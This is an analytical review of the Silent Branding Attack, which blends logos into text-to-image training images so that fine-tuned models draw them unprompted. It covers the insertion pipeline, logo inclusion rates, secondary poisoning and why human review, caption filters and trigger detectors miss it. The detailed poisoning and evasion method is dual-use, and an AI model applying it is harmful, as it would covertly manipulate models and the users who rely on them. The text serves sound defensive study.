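A trigger-free attack loses the advantage of a small $c$ because it has to affect pictures of everything. Its $c$ is 1, so $q$ is no larger than $p$. For LAION-Aesthetic, 2% of the images related to "dragon" is about 12,500, while 2% of the whole collection is 12 million. This nearly thousandfold difference comes from concept sparsity alone. Neither number predicts how many images an advertiser would need, because Nightshade's images are unusually potent and serve a different purpose from a logo.

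The captions make a trigger-free attack harder still. With "cola", every altered image strengthens a connection to the same word, and clean pictures of dogs or kitchens hardly interfere. Without a trigger word, the logo has to compete with all the clean images. Jang and colleagues later found this difference when they compared logos with and without trigger words. They also chose an easier target than a huge web collection, a fine-tuning set, where a quarter of 1,000 pictures is only 250 images.

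## March 2025: how the Silent Branding Attack blends logos into training images

The Silent Branding Attack relies on a model's tendency to reproduce whatever recurs in its training images. Jang and colleagues wrote software that draws a chosen logo into existing pictures, in a place and style that suit each one.

### The toy and ordinary overfitting

The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) on pictures of a poop emoji toy, which then appeared unrequested in the campfire scene. They demonstrated this with example pictures and didn't measure how often it happens.

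People who personalise models had seen milder versions of this. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard method, in which photographs of one particular dog are captioned "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare string of characters called the identifier. The model should draw this dog for "[V] dog" and any dog for "dog". In practice it starts to draw this dog for "dog" as well, a problem that Ruiz and colleagues call language drift.

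They measured it on 15 subjects with a score for how closely generated pictures resemble the real subject. Pictures of the subject itself scored 0.712. Pictures meant to show random members of the same class scored 0.664, so the model was drawing nearly the same dog whether or not the prompt included the rare string. To fix this, they mixed in pictures of ordinary dogs that the original model had generated. This lowered the score for random dogs to 0.493 and the score for the subject only slightly, to 0.684.

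Language drift spreads a subject to its own class, but the toy spread to scenes of every kind, probably because of the captions and the variety of the pictures. Kim and colleagues note that models rarely learn unwanted objects from diverse training photographs, because no single background or neighbouring object appears in all of them. The toy pictures varied in everything except the toy, which left the model with one constant thing to learn.

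Researchers are still working on overfitting in personalised models. *APT* (2025) describes models that draw only the backpack they were trained on and omit the person who should be wearing it. *MINDiff* (2025) suppresses a learned subject in parts of the picture where it doesn't belong, without retraining the model. A user can apply this only to a subject they know about, and the victim of a planted logo doesn't know the model has learned it.

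A logo suits an attacker better than a toy because it is easier to conceal, as Jang and colleagues point out. An attacker can put a small logo on a mug already in a picture of a kitchen, whereas a toy would be an extra object.

### What the attack has to achieve

Jang and colleagues state the task formally. The original dataset $D$ consists of images $x_i$ with captions $y_i$. The attacker's software $P$ takes an image and a logo $L$ and returns an altered image:

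$$x_i' = P(x_i, L), \qquad D_p = \{(x_i', y_i)\}_{i=1}^{M}, \qquad D' = D \cup D_p$$

$D'$ is the dataset that the attacker shares. Taken literally, the formula keeps every original alongside its altered copy, and anyone who compared the two would find the logo. The paper's written description, in which the attacker inserts the logo into some of the images, better fits a dataset where the altered copies replace their originals.

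Let $f_{\theta'}$ be a model fine-tuned on $D'$ and $f_{\theta_o}$ the same model fine-tuned on the clean dataset. The attack has three goals:

$$\text{Detect}\big(f_{\theta'}(q), L\big) > \tau \quad \text{for any prompt } q$$

$$d(x_i', x_i) \approx 0$$

$$\Delta\text{Perf}\big(f_{\theta'}(q), f_{\theta_o}(q)\big) \approx 0$$

The first line requires a detector to find the logo in the model's pictures with a score above a threshold $\tau$. Ideally, this would hold "for any prompt", and the logo inclusion rate measures how close a model comes to that.

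The second requires each altered image to stay close to its original under some measure of visual difference, $d$. This requirement is weak if $d$ compares pixels. A logo that covers 1% of a picture leaves the other 99% of the pixels unchanged, so a crude sticker would score almost as well as a carefully blended logo. The researchers used human reviewers to test separately whether people notice the logo.

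The third compares the poisoned model with one trained on the clean data, in picture quality or in how closely the pictures follow the prompt or an artistic style. In an example from Jang and colleagues, the two models start from the same random noise and produce nearly the same picture, apart from the logo. The victim has only the poisoned model, so they can't make this comparison.

The goals pull against each other. A large, frequent logo is easier for a model to learn and easier for a person to spot.

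The attack leaves the captions $y_i$ unchanged. Because they don't name the logo, the model doesn't learn to draw it only when a prompt names it. The captions also remain true, since a picture of a man at a table still shows a man at a table when his cup has an emblem on it. The victim's model can therefore still learn normally from the pair, and software that checks for conflicts between pictures and captions has little to detect, as with the Pepsi cans captioned "cola".

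The attack inserts a logo that anyone can see by looking at the right spot, whereas Nightshade makes changes that people can't see. Jang and colleagues require only that the logo be hard to detect in a single image, and they warn that the same method could plant hate symbols.

### Teaching a model the logo

The software first needs an image generator that can draw the logo. No such generator exists for a new company, and logos are unusually hard to teach to a model. *LogoSticker* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined which parts of a picture a model's attention connects to which words. The model matched the names of everyday things to the right objects, but it failed to match "logo", "symbol" and "text" to the logos, probably because logos have so little in common.

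Models are also poor at relating a logo to the object it appears on. Zhu and colleagues observe that a model can paint a pattern on a shirt or a mug more easily than on an egg or a slice of toast. They therefore trained their model on the relation "painted on" with familiar shapes, such as apples and stars, before introducing any logo.

Jang and colleagues skipped that preparation. They found that SDXL could already handle the word "logo" and the idea of one thing pasted on another, so they trained it on each logo by ordinary personalisation. The captions for this private training name the logo, so that the model will draw it on request. The public captions omit the logo, which uses the same property of training to keep anyone but the attacker from controlling it.

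At this stage, the researchers deliberately let the model overfit more than usual, because it only has to put a single logo into pictures and doesn't need to remain versatile like a model for general use.

Jang and colleagues tested six real logos, including those of Meta and NVIDIA, and eight that they had generated themselves. The generated logos are more relevant to a new brand, because neither the models nor the reviewers could have seen them before. For the real logos, the researchers collected pictures of T-shirts, mugs and other merchandise. No such merchandise existed for the generated logos, but the researchers found that another image generator, FLUX, could learn a logo from a single image and draw it on products. SDXL then learned the logo from FLUX's pictures.

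The logo is copied three times in this process. FLUX learns it from the original design, SDXL learns it from FLUX's output, and the victim's model learns it from SDXL's output. Each round can lose detail. *ReGain* (2026) compared a model personalised on real photographs with one trained the same way on the first model's output, and the second reproduced the subject less faithfully. That comparison covered personalised subjects in general, but a logo has less room for error than most because a slightly wrong version no longer advertises the brand.

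### Finding a place for it

One picture in the experiments is a tarot card with a chair in it. Once the model can draw the logo, the software finds a place for it on the card by having the model edit the whole picture and detecting where the logo appears.

The editing technique comes from *SDEdit* (2021). The software adds noise to an existing picture and has the model remove it, guided by a prompt that asks for the logo. Adding more noise can make the result more realistic but less like the original, and with too much, the model draws an unrelated picture. Jang and colleagues repeat the process with a small amount of noise, so that the layout survives while the logo gradually appears.

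On the tarot card, several logos emerged on the chair, while NVIDIA's turned into a crown. Where a logo appears depends on its shape as well as on the picture, and an attacker with thousands of images doesn't have to choose the place in each one by hand.

Jang and colleagues also tried asking GPT-4o, a language model that can interpret pictures, where to put the logo. It often chose places that seemed sensible but where the image model failed to draw the logo, such as animal fur, whose fine texture is hard to redraw. The editing method avoids this problem because the same model chooses the position and draws the logo. Jang and colleagues describe the GPT-4o failures as frequent but give no count, so the size of the editing method's advantage is unclear.

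"Silent Branding Attack" describes the logo locations found by editing as natural, but this is partly a matter of definition, because it treats wherever the logo appears as its natural location. A place where the model easily adds a logo can still look odd to a person. On tarot cards, the editing sometimes altered the lettering, which people noticed immediately.

### Checking the logo and redrawing the region

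The edited card can't go straight into the dataset because the editing usually changes small details all over the picture and sometimes adds no logo. The software therefore looks for the logo in two steps. An object detector marks everything that might be a logo, and a second model converts each marked region into a list of numbers and compares it with reference images. If the similarity is high enough, the software accepts the region as the logo and records its position.

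The references have to include the logo in several styles. Jang and colleagues found that the Hugging Face logo, a yellow smiling face, was easily confused with other round yellow shapes. Adding restyled versions of each logo made the comparison more reliable.

For the tarot card, the result is a mask, which marks the logo's position on the chair. The software now returns to the original card and regenerates only the masked region, a process called inpainting. The method is blended latent diffusion, and *Blended Latent Diffusion under Attention Control for Real-World Video Editing* (2024) gives its central step:

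$$z_{t-1} = m \odot z_{\text{fg}} + (1 - m) \odot z_{\text{bg}}$$

Here $m$ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside it, and $\odot$ multiplies position by position. $z_{\text{fg}}$ is the model's latest output under the logo prompt, and $z_{\text{bg}}$ is the original picture with a matching amount of noise. At every step the software keeps the model's output inside the mask and restores the original everywhere else. The two parts may not fit together at first, but the model takes the combined picture as input at the next step and can smooth the join. Outside the mask, the finished card keeps the details that the first edit had disturbed.

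Even when the model puts a logo in the right place, it may get the style wrong, for example by adding a bright yellow emblem to a black-and-white photograph. To prevent this, the software also gives the model the original picture as a style example. This was not enough for the tarot cards, whose style was unfamiliar to SDXL, so Jang and colleagues also included the original cards in the training that taught the model the logo.

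In small regions, the model also often draws a logo that the edge of the mask cuts off, because the equation limits where changes can occur but doesn't make the whole logo fit inside. Jang and colleagues found that copying the logo from the edited card onto the original before inpainting helps. The model then starts from a logo of the right size, and redrawing it removes the visible seams.

After inpainting, the logo on the chair is often distorted, probably largely because the model works on a compressed version of the picture, where a small logo occupies only a few positions. In the last stage, the software enlarges the area around the logo, lightly redraws it at that size and puts it back. This makes details such as the eyes of the Hugging Face logo clearer.

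Such details have to match across the training images because the victim's model learns a kind of average of them. If the emblem's eyes were in a different place in each image, the average would be a yellow blob.

### Why pasting gives a watermark

Pasting a copy of the logo at a random spot in each picture would be less work for an attacker, but it produces the watermark-like logos that Jang and colleagues wanted to avoid.

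A model trained on images with pasted logos learns to draw a flat mark on top of a scene, because that is what the images have in common. Every copy of the logo faces the viewer directly, whatever the angle of the surface behind it. It has the same colours in sunlight and in shadow, and it is placed without regard to the edges of objects. Since its position is random, nothing in the data connects it to bags, cups or walls. In the blended images, the logo bends with the cloth and darkens in the shade, so the model can learn it as a feature of objects.

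In *LogoSticker*, Zhu and colleagues also pasted logos at random places in natural scenes, but their model still fits them neatly onto objects. They used the pasted pictures only to teach the logo's exact shape. Earlier training on the phrase "painted on" had already taught the model how a pattern sits on a surface, and the user's prompt names both the logo and the object. The victim of a poisoned dataset provides neither that training nor such a prompt, so the training images themselves have to show how the logo sits on things.

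### Pictures that won't take a logo

The method needs a suitable place for the logo, which some pictures lack. Jang and colleagues report that logos were too noticeable in smooth, uniform scenes such as snowfields. They excluded images in which the insertion repeatedly failed, but don't give the number of exclusions in their supplement.

They also chose pictures that were likely to work. Their main source was Midjourney-v6, a collection of about 1.2 million generated images, from which they used 3,000. They drew 10,000 at random, ranked them by entropy and gave priority to those with the highest values. The usual formula for an image's entropy is

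$$H = -\sum_k h_k \log_2 h_k$$

where $h_k$ is the share of pixels with brightness $k$. A picture in which every pixel is the same white scores 0, and one that uses all of 256 brightness levels equally scores 8. High values tend to mean busy pictures, although a smooth fade from black to white would also score 8. If the 3,000 images came from the top of the ranking, they were the busiest 30% of the sample.

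The tarot dataset is a partial check on this, because Jang and colleagues started with all 78 cards. But the dataset is tiny, and the cards share one detailed style.

An attacker who is free to choose a dataset can realistically pick suitable pictures, but this selection limits what the results show. The reviewers who flagged at most 1.5% of the blended images as manipulated had seen only pictures that survived it. Logo insertion would probably fail more often on product photographs with white backgrounds, and the attacker would have to accept either clumsy logos or a lower poisoning ratio. For example, if only 40% of the images can take a logo, the ratio can't exceed 40%.

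The detector also affects which logos are selected, because it passes those that resemble the references and can miss heavily stylised ones, such as an emblem that has become part of a crown. The software tries again after a failure, which gives any detector that makes mistakes more chances to accept something wrongly. For example, if a detector wrongly accepted a hypothetical 2% of failed attempts, five such attempts would raise the chance of a false acceptance to almost 10%.

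Jang and colleagues then used the same detector, with a stricter threshold, to count logos in the poisoned models' output. The training images are therefore skewed towards versions of the logo that this detector recognises, which should raise the count. The detector could also miss stylised logos in the output, which would lower the count. The size of each error is unknown.

Selection also weakens the claim that the logo is independent of the prompt. Suppose half of a dataset shows plain scenes and half shows busy ones, and the attacker can alter only the busy pictures. With a poisoning ratio of 25%, the logo is in half of the busy pictures and none of the plain ones. The captions never mention the logo, but it appears more often with words such as "market" and "street" than with "snow" and "fog". A model trained on this dataset should draw the logo more often for a market than for a foggy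 field. The experiment on the Midjourney images could hardly reveal this difference if the clean images, like the altered ones, came from the busy end of the ranking.

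## How often and how clearly the planted logo appears

In the main test of the Silent Branding Attack, a model trained only on altered pictures drew the planted logo in 45% of the pictures it generated. When a quarter of the training pictures contained the logo, the rate was 10.5%. Both rates come from software that looks for regions resembling the logo, so they don't show how often a viewer could recognise it.

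### What the researchers measured

Jang and colleagues considered two kinds of victim. One fine-tunes a model on the 3,000 Midjourney images to make it follow prompts better, and the other trains on the 78 tarot cards to imitate their style. The trigger-free rates are averages over the eight invented logos and exclude the six real ones. They mostly come from SDXL with a LoRA.

The logo inclusion rate is the share of generated pictures in which a detector finds the planted logo. For each measurement, Jang and colleagues generated 100 pictures from prompts that were not in the training data and did not contain the word "logo". They tested the Midjourney models after 20 epochs and the tarot models after 50, because a model needs more passes through the small tarot set to learn its style. Their supplement lists 25 test prompts for the Midjourney models and eight for the tarot models, so many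 of the 100 pictures probably shared a prompt.

The Midjourney prompts include a giraffe near a bench, two skiers and a boat in the middle of a room. Few of them mention a product that would normally have a logo, so they are a demanding test of whether the planted logo appears regardless of the prompt, as intended.

The first-attack epoch is the first full pass through the training data after which the logo appears in a test batch of four pictures. Each test used the same prompt. For the Midjourney models this was "A backpack on sunny hill, 4K, high quality", which gives the logo an obvious place to appear.

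### Results without a trigger

| Poisoning ratio | Logo inclusion rate: Midjourney | Logo inclusion rate: tarot | First-attack epoch: Midjourney | First-attack epoch: tarot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.50% | 14.25% | 28.00 | 82.25 |
| 50% | 25.63% | 21.25% | 19.50 | 42.50 |
| 100% | 45.00% | 39.68% | 10.38 | 28.00 |

The logo appeared in generated images at rates between 40% and 57% of the poisoning ratio. Each rate would equal the poisoning ratio if a model drew uncaptioned things as often as they occurred in its training data.

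At a ratio of 100%, the fine-tuning data contained no clean images, so competition from them can't explain the shortfall. But SDXL had already learned from a huge number of pictures without the logo, and some test scenes have no good place for one. The detector may also have missed some logos.

The rates probably vary widely between logos, which the averages don't show. In four runs for another experiment, they ranged from 18% to 51%. Jang and colleagues don't give the poisoning ratio for those runs, but they attribute the difference from their main results to using other logos.

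Because the altered images contain the logo in plain view, the attacker doesn't have to tailor them to a particular model. The researchers also trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX on fully altered data:

| Model | Logo inclusion rate: Midjourney | Logo inclusion rate: tarot | First-attack epoch: Midjourney | First-attack epoch: tarot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 27.63% | 44.88% | 12.13 | 37.13 |
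| SDXL | 45.00% | 39.68% | 10.38 | 28.00 |
| FLUX | 23.88% | 33.88% | 11.00 | 76.75 |

Jang and colleagues warn against comparing the models directly, because the architectures and picture sizes differ. The models' ranking by how often the logo appears also depends on the dataset, with SDXL highest on the Midjourney images and Stable Diffusion 1.5 highest on the tarot cards. Still, the attack isn't limited to SDXL. FLUX had the lowest rates, but they found that its logos looked clearer and blended in more naturally.

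### Why a trigger needs so few images

Jang and colleagues also tested two versions of the attack with ordinary words as triggers. In one, they added "4K, high quality" only to the captions of the altered images. Many users type such phrases anyway, hoping for better pictures. The other was the concept-tied attack, which puts the logo only on backpack images.

| Poisoning ratio | Logo inclusion rate: "4K, high quality" | Logo inclusion rate: "backpack" | First-attack epoch: "4K, high quality" | First-attack epoch: "backpack" |
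|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.5% | 8.5% | 14.5 | 12.0 |
| 5% | 45.5% | 48.5% | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| 10% | 51.5% | 61.0% | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| 25% | 65.0% | 78.5% | 5.0 | 3.5 |

Every value is a whole or half number, which suggests that they averaged two runs here instead of eight.

With 5% of the images altered, or 150 in a set of 3,000, both versions did about as well as the trigger-free attack did with every image altered.

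The formula for concept sparsity, $q = p/c$, explains most of this gap if $p$ is the share of images that are altered, $c$ the share of captions that contain the trigger, and $q$ the share of images with those captions that show the logo. When only the altered images have "4K, high quality" in their captions, $c$ equals $p$, so $q$ is 1 however few altered images there are, and the fine-tuning data has no "4K, high quality" image without the logo. In a trigger-free attack with the same 150 altered images, $c$ is 1 and $q$ is only 0.05, so for any prompt the model has 19 clean examples for each altered one.

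This doesn't explain why the rate for "4K, high quality" rose from 6.5% to 65.0% while $q$ stayed at 1. At a ratio of 1%, each epoch includes only 30 altered images, apparently too few for the model to learn the logo well in 20 epochs.

It also doesn't explain why the versions with a trigger overtook the best trigger-free result at ratios of 10% and 25%. The clean images may help at those ratios, because they teach the model that the logo appears only with the trigger. Classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates whatever depends on the prompt, would then strengthen the logo. A backpack also has more room for a logo than a giraffe does.

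Both versions have drawbacks for an attacker. If the victim writes new captions, "4K, high quality" disappears, leaving a trigger-free attack with a ratio of 5%. The link to "backpack" would survive accurate new captions, but it is useful only for reaching people who ask for backpacks. Jang and colleagues give no rates for prompts without the trigger, so how far the logo spreads to other pictures is unclear.

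### What four test pictures can miss

Someone trying out a newly trained model may look at only a few pictures. If $r$ is the logo inclusion rate, the chance that $n$ pictures all lack the logo is

$$P(\text{no logo in } n \text{ pictures}) = (1 - r)^n$$

$$0.895^4 \approx 0.64, \qquad 0.55^4 \approx 0.09$$

If the logo appears in 10.5% of pictures, a set of four test pictures will contain no logo about 64% of the time. At 45%, this falls to about 9%. At the lower rate, the user would need about 27 pictures for a 95% chance of getting at least one with the logo.

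One unfamiliar emblem is weak evidence, so the user may need to see the logo twice. The chance that at least two of four pictures contain it is about 6% at the lower rate and 61% at the higher rate.

These calculations assume that the pictures are independent and equally likely to show the logo. Pictures from a single prompt may not be, as the results for FLUX on the tarot cards suggest. The logo appeared in 33.88% of FLUX's pictures across the test prompts, presumably after 50 epochs, as for the other tarot models. At that rate, four independent pictures would all lack the logo only 19% of the time. The test batch should therefore have shown it by epoch 50 or very soon afterwards, but on average it took until epoch 76.75.

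Perhaps the prompt for the test batch left little room for a logo, or a few logos took so long to appear that they raised the average. In either case, a user who repeats the same prompt can miss a logo that appears in a third of all pictures. Varying the prompts gives a better chance of finding it.

### Whether people can recognise the logo

These rates come from the same detector that checked the training images. Its score for a region is the average cosine similarity between the region's list of numbers, $u$, and the lists $v_1, \dots, v_N$ for the reference versions of the logo:

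$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{u \cdot v_k}{\|u\|\,\|v_k\|}$$

A score of 1 would mean that the region's numbers match those of every reference up to an overall scale, and a score of 0 means no similarity by this measure. Jang and colleagues counted any region that scored above 0.5 toward the logo inclusion rate. That threshold is a level of similarity, not a 50% probability. A slightly smudged emblem of the right shape may pass, since not every line or letter has to be correct.

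To check the detector, the researchers showed people and GPT-4o flagged pictures alongside the reference logo and asked whether the logo was there. Both agreed with the detector 85% of the time. Neither saw the pictures the detector hadn't flagged, so the test doesn't measure how many logos it missed.

Let $L$ be the measured rate, $A$ the share of flagged pictures that really have the logo, and $R$ the share of pictures with the logo that the detector flags. The true rate is then

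$$\text{true rate} = \frac{L \times A}{R}$$

With $L$ at 45% and $A$ at 85%, the true rate would be about 38% if the detector missed no logos, 45% if it missed 15% of them, and 55% if it missed 30%. In the 15% case, the two kinds of error would cancel out.

The rejected 15% were probably mostly garbled logos rather than unrelated shapes. With a quarter of the tarot cards altered, the detector processed an average of about 325 test pictures per logo before flagging one, so false detections must have been rare, at least in pictures from that prompt.

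The raters had the reference logo in front of them, which makes a rough version easier to identify. Ordinary viewers don't have the reference, and if the brand is new, they won't have seen the logo before. Chang and colleagues used a stricter standard in their Pepsi experiment, counting only logos that people could recognise directly.

Automatic counts can be too high or too low, as Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) found in *Token by Token, Compromised* with two other image generators, Liquid and Janus-Pro. They collected 48,000 human ratings, at least one for every picture, so people also judged the pictures that the software had not flagged. Raters could answer "no", "unsure", "key features match" or "yes", and only "yes" counted.

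In one test on Janus-Pro, the software found McDonald's branding in 42.0% of the pictures, but only 22.7% of the human ratings were "yes". Braun and colleagues note that people were stricter about finely detailed symbols, where small mistakes stand out. For an invented pear logo on Liquid, the human rate was higher than the software's, at 40.6% compared with 34.4%. Braun and colleagues' software differs from Jang and colleagues' detector, so these gaps can't be used to correct the Silent Branding rates.

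### What happens to the rest of the picture

Victims would notice the attack if it made the images worse, so Jang and colleagues compared models trained on the original data with models trained on the altered data, using the measure that mattered most to each kind of victim.

For the Midjourney models, the average match between picture and prompt fell from 0.314 to 0.313, as measured by CLIP, a model that converts both into lists of numbers and compares them. For the tarot models, the output's similarity to the style of the cards fell from 0.880 to 0.872. A victim would be very unlikely to notice either change.

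These scores summarise the image as a whole, so a small logo hardly affects them. They are good evidence that the poisoned model still works, but they don't show that people overlook the logo. The people who rated the generated images had been asked to look for it, and none of the tests measured how often people noticed it when they weren't looking for one.

### Passing the logo on to another model

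People share generated pictures, and others use them as training data. If the pictures come from a poisoned model, a new model can learn the logo from them, even if its owner never used the attacker's dataset. Jang and colleagues call this secondary model poisoning.

To test it, they generated pictures with a poisoned model from prompts that didn't contain the word "logo". They kept the pictures without any filtering and fine-tuned another model on them. The table gives the logo inclusion rates in four trials:

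| Trial | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 43% |
| 2 | 48% | 41% |
| 3 | 43% | 35% |
| 4 | 18% | 7% |

In the first three trials, the second model's rate was more than 80% of the first model's. In the fourth it was less than half, which suggests that the rate falls faster when the logo is rare. If each rate comes from 100 pictures, as in the main tests, the drop in any one of the first three trials could be due to chance. But the rate fell in all four, so some loss is likely.

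Jang and colleagues reason that a first model with a rate of 50% works like a dataset with a poisoning ratio of 50%. In the main test, that ratio produced a rate of only 25.63%, well below the 41% and 43% here. They attribute the difference to the logos. Another possible reason is that a model's own output contains the logo in a form that models can easily draw.

The second model trained only on pictures from the first, which is close to the worst case. If such pictures made up a tenth of a new dataset, and half of them contained the logo, the poisoning ratio would be 5%. Jang and colleagues didn't test a trigger-free attack at a ratio that low.

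### Other kinds of image and video generators

Liquid and Janus-Pro, the models that Braun and colleagues attacked, are autoregressive. They build a picture as a sequence of small coded pieces rather than starting from noise, and they predict each piece from those before it, much as a language model writes text.

The researchers planted the pear logo with the trigger word "smart", using 100 altered images among 10,000. When the prompt contained the trigger, their automatic count found the logo in 34.4% of Liquid's pictures and 40.4% of Janus-Pro's. It found no logos when the prompt lacked the trigger, which shows how closely the logo was tied to the word. Logos can therefore be planted in models other than diffusion models, but the researchers did not test a version of this experiment without a trigger.

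At the same 1% ratio, Jang and colleagues had reached only 6.5% and 8.5% with their triggers. The comparison doesn't show that autoregressive models are easier to poison, because 1% was 100 images in one case and about 30 in the other, and the logos and training also differed. Altered images have become easier to prepare since the Silent Branding Attack appeared. Braun and colleagues inserted their logos with a newer image editor, FLUX.2, which needed no masks or manual alignment.

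In *BadVideo*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) planted unwanted content in two video generators, LaVie and Open-Sora. They describe their attack as the first of its kind on text-to-video models. The content appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger, and then in 80% to 96% of videos, according to an automatic check. There appears to be no published test of a trigger-free logo in a video generator.

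Independent evidence on the original attack is also limited. *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned* (2026) retested the attack on FLUX and found that it had little success, but the retest was a comparison for a method of planting nearly invisible logos, not a straightforward replication.

### How realistic the poisoning ratios are

The trigger-free results cover datasets in which 25% to 100% of the images are altered. These ratios are realistic for a fine-tuning dataset, because an attacker who publishes the whole set can alter as much of it as they like. The ratio falls if the victim adds images from elsewhere. For example, adding 9,000 clean images to 3,000 altered ones lowers it to 25%.

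Pretraining, a model's original training on a web-scale collection, is a very different case. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a review of security threats, reports that an attacker could poison 0.01% of the 400 million captioned images in LAION-400M, or 40,000 images, for about $60. The lowest ratio in the trigger-free tests, 25%, would require 100 million images, 2,500 times as many.

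The same review argues that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data. Its main evidence comes from language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 altered documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger, whether it had 600 million or 13 billion weights. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The finding may not carry over to a logo planted without a trigger, because every clean picture then counteracts the poisoned ones.

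The Silent Branding results also suggest that the share matters more when there is no trigger. When 25% of the training images were altered, about 20 altered tarot cards made the logo appear more often than 750 altered Midjourney images did. Even counting repeated passes through the data, training used altered pictures about 1,000 times for the tarot models, compared with 15,000 times for the Midjourney models.

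The comparison is confounded because the tarot cards share one style and their test prompts all contain the same style phrase. A better test would keep the number of altered images fixed while adding more and more clean ones, but Jang and colleagues didn't run one.

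## Detecting planted logos: from single images to whole datasets

A trigger-free attack needs a large share of altered images, so anyone who downloads the dataset receives many copies of the logo. People who looked at such images one at a time almost never objected to them. Looking at many images together should work better, but the evidence is a small demonstration.

### Judging one image at a time

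Jang and colleagues asked reviewers to judge images as if choosing training data for a model. Each reviewer saw 25 altered and 25 original images, mixed together and shown one at a time. The altered images all had the same logo. The reviewers knew beforehand that an attacker might have manipulated some of the images. They could reject an image for several reasons, such as poor quality or a mismatch with its text, but only rejections for apparent manipulation counted towards the result.

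The chart of results has four labelled rates for human reviewers, which appear to belong to these groups:

| Dataset | Altered images flagged | Original images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 0.52% | 0.74% |
| Tarot | 1.50% | 0.97% |

The reviewers flagged altered Midjourney images slightly less often than untouched ones, so they effectively could not tell them apart. In other batches, included for comparison, they easily detected logos of a similar size pasted at random positions. The chart has no exact figure for these batches, but its scale runs to 70%, which suggests the rates were far higher.

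Half of the pictures had the same emblem, so the reviewers had a good opportunity to notice the repetition. Even at a rate of 1.5%, they could have flagged an altered image in at most 38% of the batches. But they had to judge each picture on its own, and an emblem on a mug is not odd by itself. The test shows that people rarely see signs of editing in these images, but not how many would have found the logo if the researchers had asked whether anything kept recurring.

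The researchers probably lowered the rates by favouring busy pictures, where a logo is easier to hide, and by not counting cases where a reviewer rejected a clumsy logo as poor quality.

GPT-4o received the same instructions and also judged one image at a time. It flagged 6.2% of the altered images, according to the chart, slightly more than people did. It flagged originals at a similar rate, so a user who discarded every image it flagged would lose similar proportions of clean and altered images.

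### Why caption filters let the images through

Jang and colleagues also measured how far each altered image had moved from its original. One of their measures was the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

Here MSE is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels, whose values run from 0 to 255. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. LPIPS compares the features that an image-recognition network extracts from the two pictures, and a lower value means a smaller change. It tends to match human judgements of similarity better than PSNR does. The last two rows of the table use CLIP to compare the altered image with the original and to measure how much the image's match with the caption changed.

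| Measure | Midjourney, blended | Midjourney, pasted | Tarot, blended | Tarot, pasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 24.81 | 20.59 | 21.17 | 18.68 |
| LPIPS | 0.095 | 0.121 | 0.102 | 0.126 |
| CLIP similarity to the original | 0.970 | 0.935 | 0.967 | 0.946 |
| Shift in CLIP match with the caption | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.010 |

Blending did better than pasting on every measure. On the Midjourney images, the difference in PSNR means pasting caused about 2.6 times as much squared error as blending. Yet people found the pasted logos easily and hardly ever found the blended ones, a much larger difference than one would expect from these scores. Pasted logos are noticeable because they don't fit the scene, and none of the four measures tests for that directly.

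Caption filters discard pairs whose picture and caption match poorly. The last row shows that even the pasted logos moved the match score by only 0.015 or less, so a caption filter would probably let through stickers that any person would notice. An attacker can also start with pictures that match their captions well, which leaves room for a small drop. Jang and colleagues inferred from these scores that the images would pass, but they don't report running a filter to check.

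Chang and colleagues tested two other automatic filters on Nightshade and on an attack that swaps "dog" for "cat" in captions. The first compared each training image with a picture that the model generated from its caption. It caught every Nightshade image but only 26% of the swapped captions, and it wrongly flagged 16% of clean pairs. The second flagged images with an unusually high training loss. It caught 16% of the Nightshade images and 18% of the swapped captions, hardly better than its 11% false-alarm rate. A blended logo would give both filters an even weaker signal, and there appears to be no published test of either on planted logos.

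Software that recognises brands could search the training images directly, but Chang and colleagues argue that it would miss a new brand's logo because it would never have seen it. They didn't test this argument, but it is hard to dispute for software that works from a list of known brands.

### Why a search for triggers finds nothing

Most published defences against planted behaviour in image generators look for a trigger in the prompt. They rely on the model responding differently to prompts with and without the trigger.

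*T2IShield* (2024) uses the model's attention maps, which show how strongly each word of the prompt affects each region of the picture. A trigger makes these maps unusually alike in structure, so T2IShield flags prompts that produce this pattern. Another method, UFID, uses only the pictures. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes it as generating several variations and measuring how similar they are. If a trigger forces the model to draw one fixed picture, the variations will be nearly identical.

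A trigger-free attack produces neither sign. No word in the prompt dominates the attention maps, and the pictures vary as much as they should, apart from a small logo in some of them. A trigger detector has to separate prompts that contain a trigger from prompts that don't. When the logo can appear for any prompt, the prompts can't be divided this way, and a detector that treats the model's usual output as normal will treat the logo as normal too.

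Defences that alter the prompt have the same problem. Replacing words with synonyms or changing a few characters can break a trigger, but it won't remove a logo that doesn't depend on any particular word.

Recent work has concentrated on triggers that are harder to find. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) reports that existing detectors become much less effective when the trigger is subtle, and proposes a new way to probe the model's attention for one. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (September 2026) tests its detector on five attacks, whose triggers include an invisible character, a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "o", and ordinary phrases such as "beautiful cat" and "cool car". For each attack, the test measures the share of prompts the detector sorts correctly, using 1,000 normal prompts and 1,000 that contain the trigger. This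 test can't be applied to a logo planted without a trigger, because there would be no triggered prompts to compare with the normal ones.

The versions of the Silent Branding Attack that use "backpack" or "4K, high quality" do contain something such a detector could find, but Jang and colleagues didn't test one on them.

### The nearest exception

*BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) comes closer to what detecting a trigger-free logo would require. The method checks images for content that the prompt doesn't mention and that remains when the prompt changes. It needs only prompts and images, not the model's weights or training data.

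The software first uses a language model to list the objects in the prompt and a vision-language model to list those in the picture. Because the second list can be unreliable, the software runs the vision-language model several times and keeps only objects that appear in at least half of the answers. An object that is in only the prompt or only the picture is suspicious.

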